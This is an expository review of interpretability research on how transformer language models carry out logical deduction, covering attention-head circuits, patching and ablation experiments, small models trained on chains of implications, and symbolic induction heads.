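4. Decision heads (28.12 and 30.9) attend from the colon to the letter that should begin the proof. When the model answers correctly, head 30.9 gives that letter about 80% of its attention. Its query also had a large effect.

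These shares exclude any attention to the solved examples. MLPs had little effect, except for the first-layer MLP, which probably refines the representation of individual tokens.

The researchers checked the rule-locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which changes where the heads should attend but not the answer. When they inserted keys from the swapped prompt into the model, its preference for the correct letter fell. The largest effects came from keys that the rule-locating heads use.

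The team then tested whether the circuit was sufficient. They ran the model on one question but fixed the output of every head outside the circuit, from the question letter onwards, to its value on the other question. The table shows the resulting logit difference as a fraction of the intact model's. A score of 1 matches the intact model, and −1 means an equally strong preference for the other question's answer.

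| Heads left to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The 13 heads recovered 94% of Gemma's logit difference. The circuit did no better than no circuit without the rule-locating heads or the decision heads, but Gemma still slightly preferred the right letter without the fact-processing heads.

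However, the 94% refers to the choice between A and D, which depends on finding the right rule, and not to the choice between A and B, which depends on their truth values. A circuit that raised A and B equally and lowered D could also have scored well. The facts were the same in both prompts, so freezing a head could not remove anything the model had computed about them before the question.

### Swapping the truth values

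Hong and colleagues tested the choice between A and B in a separate experiment. They changed "A is true" and "B is false" to "A is false" and "B is true", which changes the correct letter from A to B. They again patched activations between the two versions. The score was 0 if the model's preference stayed the same and 1 if it switched completely.

In Mistral, two of the fact-processing heads belong to a group of four heads that share keys. Patching those keys at the facts scored about 0.34, far higher than patching any other keys. At the colon, patching the query of decision head 19.8 scored about 0.28. Patching the keys of the decision heads had little effect, which means that earlier heads, not the decision heads, read the truth values and then influence where the decision heads attend.

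Word order helps explain this division of labour. The models process text from left to right, so the vector at "A" in "A is true" cannot contain information from "true", which comes later. A decision head that attends to "A" therefore can't get A's truth value from that position. Other heads have to attend to the end of the sentence and move the result to the colon.

Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. Fact-processing heads 25.7 and 26.12 and both decision heads had large effects when the truth values changed. Head 27.15, which is not one of the 13, also had a large effect. It may carry truth values from earlier heads to later ones, but the researchers did not have the resources to check.

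This is good evidence that both models use the truth values. But the researchers did not run a sufficiency test for the choice between A and B, and the influence of head 27.15 suggests that the 13 heads might not be enough. In Mistral, the fact-processing heads generally attended less to false facts, but they only sometimes favoured the correct fact over the others. That might be one reason Mistral makes so many mistakes on these problems.

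### "And" and "or" in Gemma-2-27B

The larger Gemma model had to handle both "and" and "or", which allowed a more direct test of whether it responds to logical form. The researchers always asked about the two-premise rule, with one premise true and the other false. They then changed "or" to "and", or the reverse, and left everything else the same. As in the table of examples above, this changes the correct first letter but not how often any letter occurs.

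Many of the heads with a noticeable effect were rule-moving or decision heads. Two others, 23.13 and 23.31, attended to the rule in question, specifically to its "and" or "or", and had the strongest direct effects on the decision heads. Two earlier heads, 20.16 and 22.13, also attended to the connective and had strong effects on 23.13 and 23.31. Because 20.16 and 22.13 did not reliably find the correct fact, Hong and colleagues suggest that they mainly pass on to later heads which connective the rule contains.

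Neither name tracking nor induction would produce this behavior, since neither takes the connective into account.

Hong and colleagues say that such heads do not seem to exist, or to have a strong effect, in Gemma-2-9B. But they tested the smaller model only on "or" problems, where it did not need to distinguish the two words, so the difference may come from the task rather than the models' size. They also had a limited computing budget for the 27B model and examined it less thoroughly than the other two.

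The circuit is also less sequential in Gemma-2-27B than in Gemma-2-9B. In the 9B model, the fact-processing heads affect the output mainly through the decision heads, while in the 27B model several of them also affect it directly.

### Whether these steps amount to applying a rule

Several steps in the circuit resemble ones from GPT-2 small. The rule-locating heads attend from the second "C" to the first, much as duplicate-token heads do with names, and the decision heads resemble name movers. After writing the first fact, Mistral and Gemma-2-9B use their rule-locating and decision heads again to find the rule to copy next.

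But matching and copying can be part of inference. To apply modus ponens, a theorem prover checks that the "P" in "P implies Q" matches the "P" it has already proved, then writes down "Q". Inference differs from mere repetition in the information that determines what gets copied. In the IOI circuit, this is mainly which name has been repeated and where. In the larger models, it includes which rule the question is about and which facts are true, and in Gemma-2-27B it also includes the connective.

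Selecting a fact because it is true is a kind of filtering. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found a small number of heads whose queries represent the condition that a list item has to meet. The researchers could extract this representation and apply it to a different list, even one in another format or language. If the fact-processing heads work similarly, a query taken from one logic problem should select the appropriate fact in another. The study also found that models sometimes instead check each item as they read it and store the result with the item.

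The circuit could still be using a procedure much narrower than logical inference. The two smaller models could answer correctly by finding the rule that contains the letter in the question, looking up the other letters in that rule, and choosing one marked "true". This procedure doesn't use the word "or", and it can ignore the direction of "implies" because the letter in the question always comes at the end of its rule.

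Reversing a rule would test this. If the prompt said "C implies A" and "A is true", nothing would follow about C. A model that used the narrow procedure would find the rule containing "C", match A to the stated fact, and begin a proof that C is true. This would affirm the consequent, a fallacy that many of the 13 base models reproduced in the Ann and Sam experiment.

Even the model's response to "and" and "or" can be described simply. It cites a true premise for "or" and a false one for "and", if there is one. The solved examples illustrate this pattern, so the model might have picked it up from them. But the logic of the task also requires this pattern, and a truth table is just a list of such cases. Gemma-2-27B therefore meets part of the working criterion for logical computation, because its choice of premise changes with the connective and does not depend on particular letters. The experiment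 did not test negation or reversed rules.

### Longer proofs with more rules

The problem has only two rules, so choosing between them is relatively easy. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) used problems with 8 to 18 rules and facts in total. The five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, wrote out each step of a longer proof. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%.

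The models were least certain when deciding which proved fact to use as a premise, whether to add another premise, and which rule to apply. One experiment shows how the second decision depends on the rules. Suppose a model has proved A and K and has just selected A. If there is a rule "A implies D", it can stop there. The researchers changed the premise of that rule to a letter the model had not proved and changed another rule to require both A and K, so the model had to select K as well.

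For each kind of decision, the team chose the 30 most influential heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 3% of the total, and the same proportion in the other models. Patching these heads at the point of decision restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and about 60% to 85% of it for deciding whether to stop. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. Most groups of these heads had a smaller effect, probably because other heads carried the same information.

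Nguyen and colleagues also found that the heads for matching a rule's conditions were in earlier layers than those for choosing a rule, even though the models had to write the premise before the rule. Whether to stop after A depends on how many premises the applicable rule requires, and a mechanism that only repeats letters would not be expected to track that number. The model is still matching, but it has to match a whole set of conditions instead of a single letter.

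Removing about 3% of heads, chosen from all three kinds of decision, reduced the models' accuracy on individual steps to almost zero. On two established logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, the accuracy of one model, phi-4, fell to 35% and 41%, which is close to chance. The models often still wrote in the correct format, but their reasoning was wrong. Removing the same number of random heads did much less damage. Removing the chosen heads also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so they were not used only for logic. Removing a head here meant setting its output to zero, which can disrupt a model in other ways, so some of the damage may not reflect lost reasoning steps.

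### Eleven laws of propositional logic

All of these problems require a model to use rules of the form "if … then". PropLogic-MI, a benchmark released in 2026, instead tests whether a model can give the truth value of an expression, as in "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is". Its 20,000 pairs of problems illustrate 11 laws of propositional logic, including one of De Morgan's laws, that "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". A model can solve the problem without having learned the law by working out the expression from the values of A and B.

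About half of the problems take one step, or "hop", and the others take two. A two-hop prompt might state that A is true, B is false, C is "A and B" and D is true, and then ask for the value of "C or D". The model first has to work out that C is false. The study tested four models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Every problem appears in two orders, with either the facts or the expression first.

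Each pair consists of a clean prompt and an altered one with the opposite answer. In 99% of pairs, the prompts differ only in the truth values of the facts. The table gives the percentage of clean prompts each model answered correctly and the percentage of pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly.

| Model | Clean, facts first | Both, facts first | Clean, expression first | Both, expression first |
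|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

A model that always answered "True" would get one prompt right in every pair and never both, so the paired score better measures whether a model responds to the facts. Mistral answered 65.1% of clean prompts correctly, but its paired score of 35.1% is only ten points better than guessing. If it had been equally accurate on the altered prompts and its errors had been independent, it would have got both right in about 42% of pairs.

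When the facts came first in the prompt, almost all of Qwen3-8B's errors were failures to change its answer when the facts changed. It answered 87.0% of the clean prompts and 88.2% of the altered ones correctly, and got both right in 75.4% of pairs. It therefore got both wrong in only about 0.3% of pairs, and in the remaining 24% it gave the same answer to both prompts.

A model can fail in this way even when it responds to the change. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared prompts like "An animal that is an amphibian is a" with versions that contained "not". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negative ones. However, adding "not" shifted the logit difference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases, so the model responded to the negation, but often not strongly enough to change its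 answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in later layers, which promoted words associated with the concept even when the prompt negated it. When they prevented heads in these layers from reading most of the prompt, accuracy on negative prompts rose to as much as 67.8%. Something similar may happen when a model fails to change its answer in PropLogic-MI. Comparing the logits within each pair would test this.

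### Evidence for copying and calculation

Some of the PropLogic-MI problems are easy to solve by copying. If A is true, "A and A" is true too, so a model can repeat the value it has just read. Copying is harder to use as an explanation when the answer is not among the stated facts. For example, if A and B are both true, "not A or not B" is false. Qwen3-14B answered 100% of the clean De Morgan problems correctly in both orders, which suggests that it does more than copy a truth value.

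But its performance on other laws was uneven. With the facts first, it scored only 54.1% on problems using contradictions such as "A and not A", which is false whatever the value of A. It scored 98.1% on those using the commutative law, which says that "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A". These figures combine problems of one and two hops, so the laws may not account for all of the difference. Still, a general procedure for "and" and "not" should handle a contradiction at least as well as a De Morgan expression.

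To see how the models reached their answers, the benchmark paper replaced activations for the facts, the expression or the question with averages, one layer at a time. Disrupting the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in middle to late layers, a pattern the paper calls staged computation. When the expression came first in the prompt, the facts still mattered in early layers and the question in late ones, so prompt order alone does not explain the pattern.

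Stages of this kind are not by themselves evidence for inference over copying, because either way the model has to process the facts before using them and move the result to the last token before answering.

The second main finding, about how the models look up facts, is that influence shifted in the middle layers from the truth values to the places where the expression mentions the corresponding letters. In "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is", for example, this would connect the later "A" with "True" and the later "B" with "False". The shift was clearest in the Qwen3 models, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral. On harder problems, the original truth values also remained influential in the late layers, possibly because the models had to retrieve them again.

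For this to work, a model must track which value belongs to which letter. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined this kind of lookup in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models relied partly on an item's position, which became unreliable in the middle of a list. They also used the associated word and a direct pointer to the item, both of which were more precise. Looking up a truth value is therefore more complicated than finding a repeated token, but it is still retrieval, and it does not explain how a model gets the value of "A and B" from "True" and "False".

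The benchmark's creators identified three types of attention head. Splitting heads attend to the commas between statements, transmission heads gather information within a statement, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. They used a formula to score each head's attention pattern for each type, then labelled the head with the highest-scoring type. This method would have sorted almost any set of heads into the three types, so the labels alone are weak evidence that the models divide the work in this way.

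The ablations are more informative. In Qwen3-14B, when the facts came first, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers by 0.74, whereas removing 64 heads from outside the three types raised it by 0.04. This contrast was much less clear in the other model families. In Llama, removing just eight heads of any type reduced accuracy to about the same level. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply even after the removal of heads from outside the three types.

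None of these experiments identifies the step that combines the truth values. They show when the MLPs matter, but not what the MLPs calculate or whether they carry out operations such as "and" and "or". Identifying that step would distinguish calculation from retrieval most directly.

The researchers also analyzed only pairs in which the model had answered both prompts correctly. This makes patching easier to interpret, because the two runs lead to clearly different answers. But it leaves out about a quarter of the pairs for the Qwen3 models with the facts first, and at least 60% for Llama and Mistral. As with the IOI circuits, the mechanisms they describe may therefore be typical of a model's successes but not of its failures or its usual behavior. If the models sometimes use the truth values and sometimes default to a fixed answer, selecting the pairs they got right would mostly reveal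 the first strategy. Hong and colleagues' attention shares for the decision heads have the same limitation, since they come only from problems that the model solved.

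## Chains of implications in small transformers trained from scratch

Researchers can identify heads in a pretrained model that help to find a rule or a fact, but thousands of other components are also active, and most of them are unexplained. A model trained from scratch on a single logical task can be small enough for researchers to trace its computation from the first premise to the answer. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. It learned to follow chains of implications, mostly through a mechanism very similar to an induction head, the mechanism behind verbatim repetition.

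### Five rules and a query

Each problem gives five rules and asks whether another implication follows from them. In the main example, the prompt is "C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F, D>E | A>F", where ">" means "implies" and the query comes after the bar. A does imply F, but showing this requires all five rules.

The model was trained to output the steps "A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, E>F" followed by a 1 for "yes". When a chain breaks before reaching the goal, the correct output lists the rules up to the break, fills the remaining places with underscores and ends in 0. Writing out steps before an answer is called chain of thought.

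Each of the six letters in the example occurs exactly twice, so the model can't find the answer by picking out an unrepeated letter. Memorisation would not help much either, because there are about 469 billion possible problems. Maltoni and Ferrara generated 4,096 problems and trained the model on 3,072 of them. It was almost 100% accurate on the 1,024 they held back, where an output counted as correct only if every token was right.

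### Completing rules, chaining them and checking the result

The model starts by copying A from the query. It then alternates between two kinds of lookup and finishes with a check.

1. **Rule completion.** After writing "A>", the model needs the letter that A implies. The first-layer head has already copied the left-hand letter of every given rule two places to the right, so the position of B in "A>B" also contains "A". It has copied the newly written A onto the ">" after it as well. From there, the second-layer head searches for a position with a copied A, finds B and outputs it.
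2. **Rule chaining.** After "A>B," the model needs a rule that starts with B. The first-layer head copies B onto the comma. The second-layer head then searches the left-hand sides of the given rules, finds the B in "B>C" and outputs "B". Rule completion supplies the C, and the cycle repeats.
3. **Final check.** Once the chain is complete, the first-layer head copies F, the right-hand letter of the query, to the last position. The second-layer head looks for F among the right-hand letters of the rules that the model has written. If F is there, the answer is 1.

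Rule completion is both ordinary induction and modus ponens. When "A>" recurs, the model predicts "B" because "B" followed it before. In this notation, that is the same operation as applying the rule that A implies B once the chain has reached A. The whole procedure amounts to deduction because each lookup starts from the result of the previous one, and the verdict depends on where the chain ends.

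The search for B returns B, but chaining is probably still needed because the chain might be broken. If no rule starts with B, the model has to write an underscore instead, and it must consult the rules to distinguish the two cases.

The search also has to ignore the B on the right of "A>B". Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the model does this by position, since left-hand letters always occupy the same places in the prompt. The procedure therefore follows implications only from left to right. Given "C>A" and A, it should not write C, which would be affirming the consequent.

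### Evidence for the mechanism

On 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head gave on average 99.2% of its attention to the expected source during rule completion and 99.8% during chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara didn't patch or ablate anything. Attention patterns alone would be weak evidence in a large model, but they are more convincing here because the model has one head per layer and no MLPs, so almost everything the second layer adds at those positions must come from the source it attends to.

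The final check has less support. The two researchers inferred it from average attention over problems with the answer "yes", and when they decoded the last position after the first layer, F ranked only third among the tokens.

About 20% of the small model's training runs converged within 250 epochs, or passes through the training data. The share rose to 80% for a larger model with six layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs. Other small models that converged worked in largely the same way, but the description applies only to successful runs.

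In one run, the model learned the parts of the procedure at different times. By epoch 30, completion and chaining worked for the first rules in a chain but not for later ones. By epoch 50, the model wrote every chain correctly, but its final verdict was right only 55% of the time, barely above chance. It learned the final check over about the next 15 epochs.

### The same answers from counting letters

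Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models to output only the 1 or 0, without the steps. Even the larger model, trained on 150,000 examples, memorised the training answers and did no better than chance on new problems. Six layers should be enough to follow five rules internally, but the model did not learn to do so.

On an earlier version of the dataset, by contrast, a model with two layers, two heads per layer and MLPs learned from 36,864 examples to give correct verdicts without written steps. This success surprised Maltoni and Ferrara, who examined the model and found no induction heads. Further tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters in the prompt.

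In that version, every problem with the answer "yes" had a complete chain of five rules, which uses six letters. Problems with the answer "no" contained a seventh letter that broke the chain. Held-out problems had the same flaw, so a model using the shortcut could still score well on them. A problem with a complete chain of four rules plus one unrelated rule would have exposed the shortcut, because its answer is "yes" but it contains seven letters. The final dataset includes such problems.

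A model trained on the flawed data *with* written steps still learned to follow the rules. The flaw let a model reach the verdict by counting letters, but counting doesn't help it write the chain, so whether a model relied on counting depended on what training required it to output.

In this comparison, the model with induction heads followed the rules, while the model without them used the shortcut. This is striking because the copying account treats induction heads as a simple substitute for inference.

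### Two-hop problems with distracting premises

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shorter kind of chain, which could also be given to pretrained models. A typical problem is "Ben is the father of Jack. Jack is the father of Luke. Therefore, Ben is the grandfather of". The answer requires two steps, or hops, from Ben to Jack and from Jack to Luke. The model must answer immediately, without writing "Jack" first.

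With only these premises, "Luke" is the only name that occurs once, so name tracking gives the right answer. If the prompt also states that Tom is the father of Sam and Sam is the father of Max, then "Luke", "Max" and "Tom" each occur once, and a model must use the question's reference to Ben to reliably choose among them.

In the base model Llama2-7B, adding one distracting chain cut the probability of the right answer by about half, with similar drops for problems about family relations, geography, biology and time zones. The model gave "Luke" and "Max" nearly equal probabilities. It could identify the names at the ends of chains, but not which chain the question was about.

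To find out how a transformer might learn to guess like this, Guo and colleagues trained one with three layers and one head per layer on a symbolic version of the task. Each prompt mixed five two-hop chains and ended with the letter that began one of them. The correct output was the letter at the end of that chain. For about 400 training steps, the model learned to guess among the five end letters. Around step 800, its accuracy began to rise abruptly and soon reached almost 100%. Skipping the MLPs made almost no difference, so the explanation lies in the three heads.

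#### Guessing by cancellation

In the chain "A implies B, B implies C", B appears on the right of one premise and the left of the other, while C appears only on the right. The model uses this difference during the guessing phase.

In the second layer, each right-hand letter attends equally to all the left-hand letters before it and collects their identities. In the third layer, the last position attends equally to all right-hand letters. Each of them raises its own score and lowers the scores of the left-hand letters it collected. B appears on both sides, so the two effects roughly cancel, while C appears only on the right, so its score only rises. The end letter of every chain gains in the same way, so the model picks among the five end letters at random and is right about 20% of the time.

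This procedure never uses the letter in the question. With a single chain, it would still always be right, because there is only one end letter. The procedure resembles the circuit that Kim and colleagues traced in GPT-2 medium, which answers syllogisms by suppressing the repeated middle term. Their prompts contained only one chain, so their experiments could not show whether the model would choose the correct chain when given two.

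#### Looking up one link at a time

After the abrupt improvement, the model uses a procedure that Guo and colleagues call sequential query.

1. In the first layer, each right-hand letter copies the left-hand letter of its premise. The position of B now also contains "A", and the position of C also contains "B".
2. In the second layer, the last position, which holds the question's A, searches for a position with a copied A. It finds B and copies it.
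3. In the third layer, the last position uses this B to search for a position with a copied B. It finds C and outputs it.

Both searches work like induction, but the model uses the result of the first, "B", as the starting point for the second instead of outputting it. Each further hop would need one more layer. Joining links in parallel would, in theory, need far fewer layers for long chains, but the transformer did not learn this method.

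Guo and colleagues built a model with just three parameters to examine why the change was so sudden. The parameters α, β and γ set the strength of the three steps above. Let S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M) be the share of attention that an item with score u receives when M other items have a score of zero. For a prompt with 2N positions and a vocabulary of V letters, the steps succeed to the following degrees:

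w₁ = S(α, N)

w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N)

w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N)

The loss is −log S(30w₃, V), so it falls only when w₃ rises, and w₃ depends on the other two steps. With 20 positions and all parameters at zero, w₁w₂ is about 0.004. Raising γ to 10 at that point would give the correct letter only 5% of the attention, hardly more than before. If the first two steps already worked perfectly, the same change would give it 99.9%. Improving one step therefore barely lowers the loss until the others are in place, and then all three improve together.

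In simulation, this small model's loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. It had no early phase of slow improvement, which fits the view that the transformer's slow phase came from learning to guess. Guo and colleagues present this as causal evidence. The simulation explains why sequential lookup would appear abruptly, but it contains only the mechanism they built into it. Blocking one mechanism while training the transformer would have been a more direct test.

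### From the small model to Llama

Guo and colleagues argue that Llama2-7B is at the stage the small transformer had reached just before its accuracy jumped. If so, a little training on two-hop problems should make it switch to sequential query. That procedure works with any number of chains, so the improvement should carry over to prompts with more distractors than the training prompts had.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. The fine-tuned model gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains, whereas the original model guessed almost uniformly. This rules out a method that works only for two chains. But the researchers inferred both the guessing and the lookup from Llama's output probabilities and did not trace its attention heads. Another procedure that uses the question to select the right chain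 could generalise just as well.

Three other base models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B, had similar trouble with one distractor. With more distractors, Llama and Qwen gave the right answer a higher probability, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the stronger models are close to the same transition, but the small model's training doesn't obviously explain why extra distractors would help.

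More recent results confirm the difficulty, though not in every model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on a problem of seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each state that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people. The model must complete the seventh sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and nearly all the models were within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and mixing in 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. When the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time, so the models could retrieve a single fact but could seldom use it to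 retrieve another.

Some much larger models can identify the correct conclusion without guessing, but how well they do so depends heavily on the form of the problem and the length of the chain. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the relevant facts and 16 decoy chains with the same relations, all of them answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi's accuracy was 29% and the others were at chance. On abstract graphs, the same models named a neighbour of a given node almost every time, but a node two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

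### Searching backwards through a tree

If each hop takes a layer, a long enough chain will need more layers than the model has. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. Their transformer had six layers with one attention head each, plus MLPs. They gave it the links of a 16-node tree in random order and trained it to write the path from the root to a chosen leaf. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

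The first step is often the hard part. Suppose the path to leaf 9 runs 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, and root 4 has another branch that starts with 13. To choose 8 over 13, the model has to work out which branch leads to 9 before it has written anything. It starts from the leaf and works backward, since every node has only one parent.

The first layer copies each link's parent to the child's position and copies the goal, 9, to the last position. The second layer finds the link that ends in 9 and retrieves its parent, 5. The third layer uses 5 to retrieve 2, and later layers continue up the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that retrieve these parents "deduction heads". They use a pair "A B" from earlier in the text to go from B to A, the reverse of what an induction head does.

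Working back from a goal to whatever would lead to it is called backward chaining, and theorem provers use it too. The model uses it to find a route that it can then follow in the valid direction. This is not the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the model doesn't conclude that a parent is true just because its child is.

Brinkmann and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence than Maltoni and Ferrara. They used causal scrubbing, replacing each head's output with the same head's output on a different tree, where the head should retrieve the same node. This recovered close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five links, the limit for six layers.

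For longer paths, the model climbs from several other nodes in parallel. It stores the partial paths at positions with no useful information of their own, such as commas, and joins them where they overlap. Replacing the contents of these positions had no effect on paths of up to four links and little effect on paths of five, but impaired the model on longer ones.

The last two layers also apply a shortcut. Every link raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child, except that links from the current node do not lower its children. A leaf is never a parent, so no link raises its score, and the model comes to favour children of the current node that have children of their own. Like the cancellation in Guo and colleagues' model, this shortcut depends on which side of a link a node appears, not on whether the node leads to the goal. A model with 99.7% accuracy can therefore combine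 search with a shortcut, and rely more on the shortcut when the search needs more layers than the model has.

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment and found a flaw in how the trees were generated. Away from the main path, a child always had a higher number than its parent. After they removed this clue, the model still reached 99.9% accuracy and worked in the same way, so Brinkmann and colleagues' explanation holds. When the model had to output only whether the leaf was reachable, however, accuracy fell from 80–90% on the flawed trees to 50–60% on the corrected ones.

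They also gave the tree task to their two-layer model without MLPs. It reached only 54% accuracy after 50 epochs when it wrote the path from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two epochs when it wrote the path from leaf to root. In the reversed order, each node it wrote was the starting point for the next lookup, so it only had to perform one lookup at a time. Written steps can therefore replace layers, but only if their order makes each step easy.

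### From possible mechanisms to pretrained models

These experiments show that transformers can do multi-step deduction with heads that match and copy, so finding induction heads in a circuit is not evidence against inference.

These results do not establish that pretrained models work this way. Maltoni and Ferrara acknowledge this, and Brinkmann and colleagues regard it as an open question for their own task. The small models were trained on only one kind of problem in one rigid format. Copying a letter exactly two places to the right is enough to link the two sides of "A>B", but it would fail in English, where the distance between "if Ann had lunch" and its consequence varies. The models trained without written steps also had enough layers for the deduction but didn't learn it, so training may not produce a procedure even if a transformer could perform it.

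Artificial experiments can also make models look less capable than they are. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and other models on invented facts, such as who a character's spouse was and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could recall each one, but their accuracy at combining them was no better than chance unless they wrote out the intermediate step. When one fact was invented and Llama had learned the other in pretraining, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly. The first experiment alone might have suggested that such models cannot combine facts internally.

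The pattern of one hop per layer may not carry over to pretrained models either. *ImplicitHop* and Guo and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, but pretrained models often have to recall them from memory. For questions that require such recall, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer to a later hop can become readable in a model's activations before the intermediate answer does, the opposite of the order that a strict sequence of lookups would produce.

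Hong and colleagues' rule-locating heads show that pretrained models look up rules by matching letters. But each of their problems needs only one rule, so the experiments can't show whether the result of one lookup guides another. The results from small models suggest how to test this in a larger one. If Llama answers the question about Ben by sequential query, "Jack" should appear at the last position in some middle layer, and "Luke" should appear there in a later layer. Replacing that "Jack" with "Sam" should then change the answer from "Luke" to "Max", even though the question still asks about Ben.

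## Abstract patterns and word meanings: induction beyond repeated tokens

The lookups in small transformers match a letter with an earlier copy of the same letter. Larger models also contain heads that do something similar when there is no useful repeated token. Some use a token's place in a pattern, and others carry over a word's meaning instead of its spelling. If this also counts as copying, the claim that a model "only copies" rules out far less than it seemed to in the Ann and Sam example.

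### Identity rules on unfamiliar tokens

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models pick up an abstract rule from two examples. Each example has three tokens, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). The tokens are random, so prior knowledge of them doesn't help. In one prompt, the first two lines are "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and the third line stops after "ks ^ ixe ^". The correct next token is "ks". Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

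Neither simple copying mechanism can do this. "ks" and "ixe" each occur once whichever rule the examples follow, so tracking repetition doesn't help choose between them. The prompt ends in "^", so strict induction would promote a token that has followed "^" before, which includes "ixe" but not "ks".

Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages.

1. **Symbol-abstraction heads** work in early layers, at the third token of each complete example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac". They mainly carry over that token's place in the example and not its identity, so the position now holds something like "same as the first item". This is the variable A.
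2. **Symbolic induction heads** work in middle layers, at the final "^". They attend to the third token of each complete example and bring back the variable stored there, which predicts that another A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** work in later layers, also at the final "^". They use the predicted variable to find "ks", the first item on the current line, and copy it.

The second stage is a form of induction because it predicts the next item from what came at the same point in earlier examples. But the usual test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, does not identify the heads that do this. Across all heads in the model, scores on the two measures had a correlation of only 0.11.

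### Patching the rule without the answer

To separate variables from tokens, Yang and colleagues paired prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The ABB partner of the prompt above has the lines "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest" and "ixe ^ ks ^", with the answer "ks". If a head carries only the answer, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the earlier one should change nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should apply ABB to "ks ^ ixe ^" and favour "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

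Patching pushed the model towards this answer. The effects appeared in early layers at the third token of each example, and in middle layers at the last position, as expected from the first two stages. In another comparison, the rule stayed the same but the last two tokens swapped places, which changed the answer. Here the effects came from later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

The researchers then removed the heads of each type one by one, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to lower the probability as much.

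The same three stages appear in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol-abstraction heads. The IOI and syllogism circuits both come from GPT-2 models, so some of the best evidence for simple repetition comes from models that seem to lack this more abstract mechanism.

### How abstract the variables are

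A simple classifier trained on the outputs of the symbol-abstraction or symbolic induction heads could distinguish ABA from ABB with 98% accuracy, even on prompts with entirely new tokens. The outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens, however, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models carry out a symbolic process exactly or only approximate one.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this by moving the rule from one prompt to another. Given only two tokens and no examples, Gemma 2-2B almost never followed the ABA rule (1%). When Wessel patched in the outputs of 16 heads from prompts with ten examples, the model repeated the first token 56% of the time if the examples followed ABA, and the second token 73% of the time if they followed ABB. The two prompts in each pair ended in the same tokens, so the retrieval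 heads could have carried over the answer itself, but patching those heads alone raised ABA accuracy only to 18%.

Wessel also patched symbolic induction heads between prompts that had no tokens in common, this time adding the signal to prompts with one example. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked as well as patching between prompts with matching tokens (83% accuracy on ABA in both cases). It had about 69% of the effect of matching-token patching in Gemma and about 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The signal therefore seems to be abstract in Llama but partly tied to particular tokens in the two smaller models.

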